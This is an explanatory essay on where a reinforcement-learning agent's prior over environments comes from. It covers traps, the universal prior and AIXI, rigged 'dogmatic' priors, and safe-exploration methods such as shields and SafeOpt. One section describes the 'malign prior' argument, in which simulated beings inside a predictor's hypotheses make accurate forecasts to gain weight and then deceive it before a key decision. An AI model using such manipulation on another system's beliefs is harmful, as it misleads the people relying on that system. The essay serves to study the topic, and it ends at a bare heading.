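# Who can supply a prior over environments that is both safe and correct

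## What a prior over environments does, and what "safe" and "correct" demand of it

A *prior over environments* is the set of probabilities that an agent gives, before it acts, to the different ways its world might work. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning from reward. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, usually a program, and its *environment* is whatever responds to those actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a number called the *reward*, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward over time. A chess program and a Mars rover both fit this description.

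An agent can correct most of its early mistakes by trying things and observing the results, so its initial beliefs usually matter little. But a few mistakes prevent it from trying anything else. How it behaves when it could make one of these depends on its prior, which must come from a mathematical rule, the designers, evolution (for animals), or people who show or tell the agent what to avoid.

### From prior to posterior

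The agent begins with a list of hypotheses, each a full account of how the environment would respond to any sequence of actions. The prior gives every hypothesis a weight, and the weights add up to one. Observations then shift the weights by Bayes' rule, and the shifted weights are the *posterior*. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, state the rule for an agent with any history of actions and observations. In words:

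posterior weight of a hypothesis = its prior weight × the probability it gave to the history ÷ the probability that the weighted average of all the hypotheses gave to the history

Two consequences of the update rule matter when the environment may be dangerous. Because the rule multiplies, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the agent sees. Two hypotheses that assign the same probability to everything the agent has seen keep the same odds relative to each other.

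Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, uses coin flips to show what a prior can and can't do. Suppose an agent assumes that the flips are independent and gives equal weight to every possible bias of the coin. If the flips really are independent with a fixed bias, the agent's prediction settles on that bias. Now suppose the flips instead come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on). At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about two-thirds to the outcome that won't appear at all in the next run. More data never fixes this, because the agent's prior doesn't include the true pattern.

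*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is on the list, with some weight above zero, however small. It allows strong guarantees where mistakes can be repaired. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proved that if some single way of acting does well in the long run in every environment on the list, then an agent that maximises expected reward under its prior does too. This holds even if the weights are inaccurate, as long as they are above zero. His example is the class of *ergodic* environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. For these, the result requires an agent that looks far enough ahead.

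### Traps

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe ergodic environments as ones where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They add that most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, a robot helicopter learning to fly cannot recover on its own after a crash.

The crashed helicopter is in a *trap*, a state that the agent cannot leave and in which most of the value it could have achieved is permanently lost. Entering a trap is one kind of *catastrophe*, an error the agent cannot make up for later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

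Small risks of entering a trap compound over time. If an agent is never reset, *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) calculates its chance of still being free after many steps by multiplying its chances of avoiding the trap at each step. With a risk of one in a thousand per step, that chance is about 37% after 1,000 steps and under 1% after 5,000. Regular resets limit the damage because each new episode starts outside the trap, but a car that crashes on a real road isn't reset.

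Trial and error makes this worse, because an agent that tries everything also tries the traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to explore so thoroughly that every event either happens or moves permanently out of its reach. This includes its own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, which is a fairly mild condition.

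The guarantee is also less reassuring than it sounds. Leike and colleagues point out that once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad and therefore all optimal. An agent that has crashed its helicopter would still count as acting optimally.

The simplest form of the difficulty is the *Heaven or Hell* problem. An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gave an early version with two mirror-image environments and concluded, "No single system can perform well in both environments". Whichever action the agent picks, there is an environment in which that action leads to low reward forever. Tossing a coin still leaves it an even chance of that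 outcome in each environment.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the same point in terms of *regret*, the gap between what the agent earns and what the best policy would have earned. Whatever the algorithm, regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of two mirrored worlds. Plaut and colleagues sort researchers' solutions into those that assume every error is recoverable, those that give the agent prior knowledge, and those that let it ask for outside help. The first group avoids the problem by assuming away the danger, while the other two bring in knowledge the agent did not have.

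### Two levers

A milder example shows what the prior does. An agent can pull lever A or lever B each round. Lever A pays 0.6 a round. In a *safe world*, lever B pays 1 a round. In a *trap world*, the first pull of B leaves the agent with 0 a round forever, whichever lever it pulls afterwards. The agent knows all this but not which world it is in, and it assigns probability *p* to the trap world.

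Lever A is worth 0.6 a round. Lever B is worth 1 with probability 1 − *p* and 0 with probability *p*, so its expected value is 1 − *p*. An agent that maximises expected long-run reward therefore pulls B only if *p* is below 0.4.

An agent that cautiously keeps pulling A will never learn which world it is in. Lever A yields 0.6 in both worlds, so the outcome of each pull is equally probable under both hypotheses, and after a thousand pulls the posterior is still *p*. A single pull of B reveals which world it is, but in the trap world the agent can no longer use that knowledge.

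Real environments often give some information before the fatal step. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot who learns the controls of a model helicopter by lifting it barely off the ground and putting it straight down again, staying low enough to land safely. This works because how the helicopter behaves near the ground is evidence of how it would behave higher up. A similar clue in the two-lever example would be a warning lamp that is lit in 90% of trap worlds and 10% of safe ones. If the agent starts at *p* = 0.1 and the lamp is lit, Bayes' rule raises *p* to 0.5 and the agent pulls A. If the lamp is dark, *p* falls to about 0.01 and the agent pulls B.

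But the 90% and the 10% are also part of the prior. Without them, an agent could watch the lamp forever and learn nothing about lever B. An agent can learn about a trap from safe observations only if it already has beliefs that connect the two.

### Safe and correct

A *safe prior* keeps an agent that acts on it out of traps. A *correct prior* gives real weight to the true environment, and its probabilities match how often dangers occur. A correct prior may still be unsafe, because an agent that knows the true odds can still fall into a trap, as in the lever example.

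Suppose 100 of 1,000 worlds are trap worlds. An agent with the accurate *p* = 0.1 pulls B in every world. It falls into the trap in 100 worlds and earns 1 a round in the other 900, an average of 0.9 across all 1,000. An agent with *p* = 0.5 overstates the danger fivefold, so it pulls A in every world, never falls into a trap, and earns 0.6 a round.

| Trap worlds per 1,000 | Agent's *p* | Lever it pulls | Worlds in which it falls into the trap | Average reward a round |
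|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 (correct) | B | 100 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 (too high) | A | 0 | 0.6 |
| 600 | 0.6 (correct) | A | 0 | 0.6 |
| 600 | 0.1 (too low) | B | 600 | 0.4 |

So a correct prior is safe when traps are common and unsafe when they are fairly rare. The accurate agent in the first row isn't making a mistake by its own measure, since 0.9 is higher than 0.6. Someone who could spread a stake across all 1,000 worlds would want that agent, but someone who lives in one world and can't be compensated by the other 999 might reasonably prefer the agent in the second row.

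One objection is that the fault lies in the reward, not the prior, because the reward for ruin should be below 0. Suppose a trap gives a reward of −*L* a round. Lever B is then worth 1 − *p* − *Lp*, and the agent pulls it only if *p* is below 0.4/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 9 the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.04, so the agent with the accurate *p* = 0.1 leaves lever B alone. A correct prior is much safer when the reward fully reflects how bad ruin is, but somebody then has to decide how bad it is.

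Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect by deliberately making the prior wrong. The true environment pays rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of −*L*, a large loss that never occurs. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose. They note that whether a standard agent of this type avoids traps or walks into them depends on its prior, and they chose theirs for the behavior it produces.

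A safe prior can be less precise than a correct one, because every value of *p* above 0.4 produces the same behaviour. But it still has to err in the right direction. If the trap were behind lever A, a strong suspicion of lever B would lead the agent into it. In Heaven or Hell, where neither action has a track record, no prior is safe in both worlds. General pessimism about untried actions protects an agent only if it already has a tolerable option.

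Excessive caution also tends to last. The agent with *p* = 0.5 never pulls B, so it never finds out that 900 of its 1,000 worlds were safe. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a general version of this using a "dogmatic prior", which gives high probability to zero reward forever if the agent ever departs from some chosen policy. While the agent follows the policy, this zero-reward hypothesis makes the same predictions as the agent's other beliefs, so its probability never changes. The agent keeps following the policy, even a bad one, as long as it expects more than a very small reward from doing so.

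*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles the two levers. One arm pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000, which is a huge loss but not a state the agent can't leave. When 99% of worlds were risky, an agent whose prior matched this had a catastrophe rate of 4%, while an agent whose prior put the figure at 1% had a rate of 65%.

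The same tradeoff appeared when only 1% of worlds were risky. The agent with the accurate prior suffered catastrophes at a rate of 1.5%, with a median regret of 0.4. An agent that always planned for the worse of the two kinds of world suffered none, but its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times as high.

### Dangers that are not on the list

In all of these cases, the agent gives the trap a nonzero probability. If *p* is exactly 0, the agent pulls B however large *L* is, because any loss multiplied by zero is zero. It then sees a reward of 0, to which every hypothesis on its list gave probability 0, so it can't update its beliefs with Bayes' rule without dividing by zero.

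Real agents are bound to have gaps of this kind. Aryal and colleagues observe that the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no workable list of hypotheses can include a complete description of it. An agent that does well under every hypothesis on its list can also do badly in a world that isn't on it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an explainer on a web forum, describes an agent whose hypotheses all treat each observation as an independent draw. The agent takes a bad action for as long as its observations strictly alternate. This barely hurts its performance under any hypothesis on the list, because the pattern soon breaks under all of them. But in a world where the observations always alternate, the agent takes the bad action forever.

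Realizability rules such cases out by assumption, and Ebtekar and Cohen also rely on it. Even when it holds, it gives less protection than it seems to. The agent with *p* = 0.1 had the trap world on its list and fell into the trap anyway. Hutter's result allowed small weights to grow with experience, but here a single pull of lever B springs the trap before the weight can grow.

The agent's beliefs about danger come from a *supplier*, the person, process or data that determines which hypotheses are on the list and how much weight each one gets. A *novel danger* is a catastrophic possibility that the supplier has never met in any form it would recognise. Kosoy argues that needing prior knowledge is not such a strong demand, because people already have the knowledge for any task a person can accomplish, and the hard part is transferring it to the algorithm. That is reasonable for levers A and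 B if people have been pulling them for years, but nobody would have experience of pulling a lever C that appeared tomorrow. We therefore need to know where a supplier's number *p* comes from, and what number it would give for a lever that nobody has pulled.

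## Why no neutral mathematical rule can supply the prior

Taking the prior from a formula avoids depending on any supplier's experience. The best-known candidate is the *universal prior*, which goes back to work by Ray Solomonoff in 1964. It includes every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight.

Simplicity here means the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment on a *universal computer*, meaning one that can run any program. If that program is *n* bits long, the environment gets a weight of 2^−*n*, so each extra bit halves the weight. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) explains that the rule combines Occam's razor with the principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits the observations. Every computable environment starts with a weight above zero, so the agent can always learn from evidence that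 one of them is true, even one in which a lever C appears tomorrow.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the idealised agent that maximises expected reward under this prior. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute the prior's weights exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, though others may do better in particular environments.

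Suppose AIXI faces the two levers and has narrowed its list to two programs, one for the safe world and one for the trap world. If the trap program is one bit longer, it has half the weight of the safe program, so *p* is 1/3 and the agent pulls B. If the programs are equally long, *p* is 1/2 and the agent pulls A forever. A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, so the choice of computer can determine whether the agent risks ruin.

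### The choice of computer

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller shows how much the choice of computer can matter. If we toss a coin a million times and record the results as a string of bits, an ordinary computer almost certainly has no shortcut for producing that string, so it gives the string a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. We can then build a second computer that prints the string when its input is a single 0. When the input starts with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. The second computer can still run every program, though each program needs one extra bit, but it gives the string a probability above one half.

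*Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies program length, treat the choice of universal computer as largely insignificant because their theorems hold for every universal computer. Any universal computer can imitate any other with a translator program of fixed length, so switching computers changes program lengths by at most a constant. Giving the choice little weight is reasonable if the agent only predicts. It makes a limited number of wrong guesses about a computable sequence, and a different computer shifts that limit by a constant.

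Limiting an acting agent to a constant number of extra mistakes does not protect it if one mistake is fatal. An acting agent also sees only the results of what it did, whereas a predictor finds out the right answer after every guess. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns the true value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't take. They construct two universal priors that make AIXI misbehave, which shows that it can have no guarantee that holds regardless of which universal computer defines the prior.

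### The indifference prior

The *indifference prior* is for an agent that cares only about its first *m* steps. Suppose the agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter start from an ordinary universal computer and build a rigged one whose programs all begin with *m* extra bits, one for each step. At each step, the rigged computer passes the agent's action to the simulated environment unchanged if the bit is 0 and switches it to the other action if the bit is 1.

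The extra bits can form 2^*m* patterns, which get equal weight because they are equally long. Together, the patterns turn any sequence of actions the agent picks into every possible sequence, with the same weight on each. With two levers and a single step, for example, half the weight goes to programs in which pulling lever A has the effect of pulling lever B. The agent therefore expects the same observations and rewards whatever it does, so its behaviour depends entirely on how its programmer told it to break ties between policies.

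This works only for the *m* chosen in advance. If the agent's lifetime grows but the computer stays the same, the proof no longer applies.

### The dogmatic prior

The *dogmatic prior* from the previous section has no such limit. One exists for any policy that a program can carry out and any small ε > 0. It gives a weight of 1/2 to the "hell" environment, where the reward is 0 forever after any departure from the policy, and a total weight of ε/2 to the ordinary prior. Every computable environment still has a weight above zero, so the dogmatic prior is universal.

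If ε is 0.01, the hell environment has 100 times the weight of everything else combined, or about 99% of the total. As before, that share never changes while the agent obeys the policy. Departing from the policy gives no reward in the hell environment and at most 1 per round otherwise, so its expected value is below 0.01. The agent obeys whenever obeying has an expected value above 0.01 under the ordinary prior.

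With the two levers, a dogma can make the agent overcautious or reckless. If the policy is "always pull A", the agent never tries B, even if B is almost certainly safe. If the policy is "always pull B", the agent pulls B even when the ordinary prior puts the chance of a trap at 98%. It expects 0.02 a round from B and less than 0.01 from A, because it now believes A leads to hell.

Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI earns almost exactly what that policy would earn, in every environment. If the agent's lifetime is finite, some universal prior makes it copy any given policy step by step. For instance, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. Choosing a prior can therefore amount to choosing behaviour. Someone who knew a safe policy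 could enforce it this way, but the knowledge of what is safe would come from that person, not from a neutral mathematical rule.

### Looking for a natural computer

Nobody would choose these computers by accident, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. The difficulty is to say what makes a computer natural. One test is to require short translators, in both directions, between the computer and some reference machine. Leike and Hutter work out upper limits on what their constructions would cost:

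| Prior | Extra bits to run the ordinary computer on the rigged one | Extra bits to run the rigged computer on the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | *m* | enough to describe the ordinary computer and *m*, plus a constant |
| Dogmatic | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | enough to describe the ordinary computer, the policy and ε, plus a constant |

The test catches the indifference prior if the agent lives long, since a million-step lifetime requires a million bits. It is much weaker against dogmas, because with ε at 0.01, ordinary programs become only 7 bits longer on the rigged computer. The added length in the other direction depends mainly on how complicated the policy is, and "always pull B" is very short. The test also needs a reference machine, so, as Leike and Hutter concede, it only moves the choice to that machine.

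Müller tried to rank computers without choosing a reference machine or relying on anyone's judgment, but he proved that his method fails. It assumed that unnatural computers should be hard to imitate. A universal computer is fed random bits, so that it imitates one computer after another, and each computer is ranked by how often it turns up. These frequencies don't settle down, because there is an infinite chain of computers, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the process can move down the chain and never return. Müller argues that other attempts will fail too, because one can always reassign which string stands for which object and get an equally good set of computers.

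### Exploring everything

Leike and Hutter blame these failures on a lack of exploration: the agent starts pursuing reward before it knows much, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding exploration, for example by *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. This lets the agent escape a dogmatic prior, because it eventually draws something other than the hell environment. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the method eventually acts optimally whichever environment on the list is the true one. But his result that regret grows more slowly than time requires an environment where the agent can recover from mistakes.

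The lever example shows why he needs that condition. Suppose the agent is in the trap world and *p* is 0.5. Each draw has a one-in-two chance of picking the safe world, and if it does, the agent pulls B. The agent learns nothing from pulling A, so the odds stay the same at each draw, and the chance that it has avoided B after ten draws is about one in a thousand.

Cohen and colleagues' result on agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment relies on a similar need to try everything. They suppose that such an agent has tried some course of action a number of times and then stopped. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but in it one more try brings the highest possible reward forever. The guarantee covers this environment too, so the agent has to try again. The same argument applies after every later attempt, so the agent tries everything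 infinitely often, provided the opportunity keeps coming up.

If opportunities for the agent to destroy itself keep recurring, and each one it takes has at least some fixed chance of destroying it, then its probability of surviving endless attempts is zero. It can escape only if such opportunities stop for good, which Cohen and colleagues call being "incapacitated". This would be no handicap for a chess program, but a capable agent in the real world would lose most of its freedom to act.

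The theorem assumes that the true environment has no source of near-maximal reward that lasts forever, because an agent that found one could settle there and stop exploring. But the same result holds without that assumption for the three best-known agents with such guarantees, including the Thompson sampler. In a version for agents that become optimal only on average over time, destruction either happens or stops being regularly possible. Neither version specifies when destruction would happen, so an agent might do well for a very long time first.

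AIXI avoids this fate because it can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially thinks there is an even chance that this time never comes. Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile. But if a try at step 100 fails, the agent's estimate of the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1 in 103, and it does better by never trying it again. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given their theorem, though it leaves the agent relying on its prior. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

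### Hypotheses with inhabitants

A stranger objection is that some hypotheses in the universal prior contain agents who want to influence it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2016 blog post. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains it with an imaginary programming language where the programmer must type every character ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to call Python and write the program there. So the shortest program for a task may be a roundabout one, and the universal prior does not penalize it for taking longer to run.

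The shortest program that predicts an agent's observations might therefore simulate a whole universe with simple laws, where intelligent beings evolve. These beings could work out that their universe is one of the programs in someone's prior. They could then make accurate predictions for a long time, so that their program gains weight, and make a false one just before an important decision. Xu guesses that such a universe takes 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. Describing the circumstances of an important decision might take a million bytes, so specifying a universe whose inhabitants care about that decision could take far fewer. For an agent at lever B, the false prediction would be that B is safe, and nothing it had seen earlier would have revealed the deception.

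A program that predicts well and then switches seems like it should be longer than one that just predicts well. Xu answers that nobody has to write the switch into the program, because it follows from the beings' own reasoning. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a harder problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people using a practical substitute, but that substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe is very slow. One commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require full knowledge. For example, an expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will weigh the panel's advice without building a copy of the government.

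*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a move from scepticism to partial agreement. The universal prior does not assume that its observations come from a sensor attached to a thinking machine, so specifying one takes extra bits. A universe whose inhabitants seek out decision-makers needs fewer of these bits. Still, Wyeth lists many things that would have to go right for these inhabitants. Their universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power, and they must care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. No one has proved or refuted Christiano's argument, so it is a much weaker reason to distrust the universal prior than Leike and Hutter's constructions.

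Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior. A powerful predictor with some other prior could also conclude that it is probably in a simulation, and shift its forecasts towards whatever the simulators would want it to see. If so, a different formula would not help. Matolcsi attributes the problem more to asking the predictor for bare probabilities, without weighting each possibility by how much the decision matters if it is true.

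## Priors written by designers

If no formula can supply the prior, the agent's designers can write it themselves. Engineers commonly describe dangers in one of four forms, and each requires them to know something different beforehand.

| What the designer writes | What the designer must already know | In the two-lever example |
|---|---|---|
| A list of forbidden states | Every catastrophic state, and which actions lead to it | "Never enter the state that follows B in a trap world" |
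| A starting set of safe options, plus a limit on how fast risk can change | At least one safe option, and a limit that really holds | "A is safe, and so is any lever similar enough to A" |
| A safe policy | A way of acting that avoids traps wherever the agent may find itself | "Always pull A" |
| Numerical beliefs about where each action leads | The probability of each outcome, and how much risk is acceptable | "B is a trap with probability 0.1" |

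A safe policy protects an agent only while the agent follows it. To learn a better policy, the agent must depart from the safe one, and it then needs another form of prior to determine how far it can go. The safe-policy studies that Plaut and colleagues cite also reset the agent periodically.

### Forbidden states and shields

Moldovan and Abbeel showed in 2012 that a list of forbidden states, seemingly the simplest form of prior a designer could write, isn't enough. They constructed a small environment in which a safe policy and a ruinous one take the same action in the same state, but a different number of times. Similarly, each crossing of a worn bridge might carry a small chance of collapse. Crossing once may be acceptable even if crossing every day for a year is not, and labeling the bridge safe or forbidden can't capture that difference.

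They therefore applied the word "safe" to policies instead of states. A policy is safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it could return to its starting point with at least a probability that the designer chooses. The agent calculates this probability from its prior, and the result can be badly wrong if it first averages its hypotheses into a single model. Suppose a button opens the only gate home in one world and does nothing in another, and the agent considers the two worlds equally likely. In the averaged model, each press works half the time, so ten presses seem to open the gate with 99.9% probability, when the real probability is still 50%.

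A *shield* combines a list of forbidden states with a model of the environment. It calculates how likely each action is to lead to a forbidden state and blocks those that are too risky. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents learning to cross a simulated grid without slipping into lava, with risk limits of 1% and 0.1%. The shielded agents had few accidents, while an unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training.

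The software in this experiment generates the model directly from the simulated grid, so it is accurate by construction. Nobody can generate a model of a real road or hospital this way. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that learn the model from experience instead. In most of its test environments, these shields allowed about as many accidents as shields that had the true model. But the agent first updated its model after 1,000 episodes, and until then its behaviour depended on its initial assumptions.

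### Exploring outward from a safe start

The second form in the table needs no model of the whole environment. Its best-known example is SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm for *safe Bayesian optimisation*, which means searching for the best setting of a machine without trying a dangerous one. Suppose an engineer is tuning one setting of a drone's flight controller. Each test flight gets a score, and a score below 0 means a crash. The engineer supplies one setting known to be safe and a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how fast the score can change, here to at most 2 points per unit of the setting.

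SafeOpt models the unknown scores with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole curves. After a few flights, the process gives every untested setting a predicted score and a standard deviation, which is small near tested settings and large far from them. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out the steps that follow:

1. The algorithm draws a band around the predicted curve, extending β standard deviations above and below it.
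2. It takes the lower edge of the band at each setting it already considers safe and subtracts the most the score could fall on the way to a neighbouring setting. If the result is still above 0, the neighbour is also safe. With a lower edge of 0.5 at setting 3, for example, every setting from 2.75 to 3.25 is safe.
3. Among the safe settings, it picks out those that could turn out to be the best and those that could prove new settings safe if the flight goes well.
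4. It tries whichever of these has the widest band, records the score and starts again.

The safe region grows outward from the engineer's first setting. If the true curve lies inside the band everywhere, no flight crashes. The designer chooses an acceptable probability δ, such as 1%, that the curve leaves the band, and theorems give how large β must be to stay within that limit.

### The constant nobody can measure

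In one version of the theorem, the formula is

β = *B* + (*R*/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(*I* + *K*/λ)/δ))

A computer can calculate the second term from the noise in the measurements (*R* and λ) and the similarity between the tested settings (the matrix *K*). The difficulty is *B*, an upper limit on the curve's *RKHS norm*, a measure of roughness that is large for curves with many sharp wiggles. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the curve, provided its norm is below *B*. The guarantee therefore depends on the designer setting *B* high enough.

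Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer turn practical knowledge into a value for *B*. Measurements don't determine it either. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that a finite set of measurements generally yields only an underestimate of the norm. The smoothest curve through the data can't be rougher than the true curve, but the true curve may have a spike between two data points.

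Such spikes are most likely near unsafe settings. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan et al., 2025) gives the example of a system whose deviation from its target is multiplied by a constant at each step. With a constant of 0.9999, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. A tiny change in the constant can therefore make a stable system unstable, and measurements taken well inside the stable region would give little hint of this.

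To see how much a wrong value matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random curves with a norm of exactly 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with δ set to 1% for the versions that use the formula. They also tested a fixed β of 2, a common shortcut that avoids choosing *B*.

| Version of SafeOpt | Runs that never got started | Runs with a safety violation (average) | Runs with a safety violation (worst curve) |
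|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| *B* = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% |
| *B* = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| *B* = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |

With *B* too low, the average rate was 0.86%, but the theorem guarantees at most 1% for every curve, and on the worst curve the rate was 13 times as high. An engineer with one machine has one curve and can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones. Setting *B* very high to be safe doesn't solve this, because the algorithm then often has no new setting it is allowed to try. Even with the correct value, nearly a third of the runs couldn't get started.

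*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that most practical applications still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. One team covered in the review reported safety violations caused by giving their Gaussian process the wrong parameters.

### Attempts to replace the constant

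Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt is safe in practice while it relies on *B*. Their alternative, LoSBO, decides what is safe using only the Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise, not the band. If a flight scores 0.6 and the noise is at most 0.1, the true score is at least 0.5, so with a Lipschitz constant of 2 points per unit, every setting within 0.25 is safe.

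In the 2024 tests, LoSBO had no safety violations and failed to start in only 0.018% of runs. But the experimenters calculated the Lipschitz constant from the true curve and added 10%, which an engineer facing an unknown machine can't do. They suggest deriving it from physics or detailed simulations. Using a Lipschitz constant is progress because engineers understand a limit on the rate of change much better than an RKHS norm, but the designer still has to get the number right before the first test.

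Tokmak and colleagues estimate *B* during the search instead. Their algorithm generates many random curves that fit the measurements so far, calculates their norms and picks a value near the top of the range. In a test with 200 known curves, the estimate was too low for 2, below the 10% that the method allows. The algorithm also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials, none of them unsafe. However, the proof assumes that the norm of the true curve comes from the same distribution as those of the random curves. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to imposing a prior on the true curve, so the designer still has to guess a distribution instead of a single number.

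Wenzel and colleagues can estimate the norm more rigorously, but their method requires noise-free measurements that are safe to take anywhere. The method suits approximating a slow computation with a faster one, since a computer can safely run the slow version on any input, but it doesn't help with a machine that might crash. The algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again requires a known value of *B*.

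### Beliefs about where each action leads

Designers can also give the agent probabilities directly. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with an agent that has to cross a slippery bridge on a 20 × 20 grid. The agent can move in four directions or stay put. The action it chooses happens 96% of the time, and each of the other four happens 1% of the time.

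The designers wrote each prior as a count of imaginary past attempts at each action, to which the agent adds its real experience. The accurate prior had 100 attempts, of which 96 went as intended and one went to each of the four other outcomes. The rough prior had 16 attempts, 12 of them successful, which put the chance of slipping in any particular wrong direction at 6.25%. The uninformative prior had one attempt for each of the five outcomes, which made them equally likely.

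Before each move, the agent estimates its chance of entering an unsafe square within two steps, adds a margin for uncertainty, and rules out actions above a risk limit. If every action is above the limit, it takes the one that seems least risky. The table shows averages over ten agents.

| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Failures | Successful crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative (20% per wrong direction) | 1% | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 |
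| Rough (6.25%) | 1% | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 |
| Accurate (1%) | 1% | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 |
| Accurate (1%) | 0.33% | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 |
| None (ordinary learning with a penalty for failure) | None | 1,500 | 990.5 | 414.6 |

As with the two levers, the more accurate prior was less safe. With a 1% limit, the agent with the accurate prior failed almost 30 times as often as the agent with the rough one. Mitta and colleagues explain that the accurate agent correctly judged the risk of walking next to an unsafe square to be about 1%, so it regularly walked there and sometimes slipped. The rough agent overestimated this risk and kept one square further away.

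The accurate prior led to more failures because a risk limit of 1% per decision was too high for an agent that makes many such decisions. When the designers lowered the limit, failures with the accurate prior fell to 1.1, and the agent crossed more often than it did with the rough prior. The rough prior's advantage also depended on which actions were available. When the designers added diagonal moves, for a total of nine actions, the two agents failed about equally often at the 1% limit (14.5 times with the rough prior and 15.4 with the accurate one), but the agent with the rough prior crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes, against 391.7 for the agent with the accurate one.

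The uninformative prior was the closest to a neutral starting point, and it did worst of the three. Near an unsafe square, every action looked too risky, so the agent picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action looked the safest, and the agent kept choosing it. One agent repeatedly chose not to move and stayed on the same square until it happened to slip off.

All of these agents got a new episode after each failure, so none of the failures was a trap.

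### How far to trust a designer's numbers

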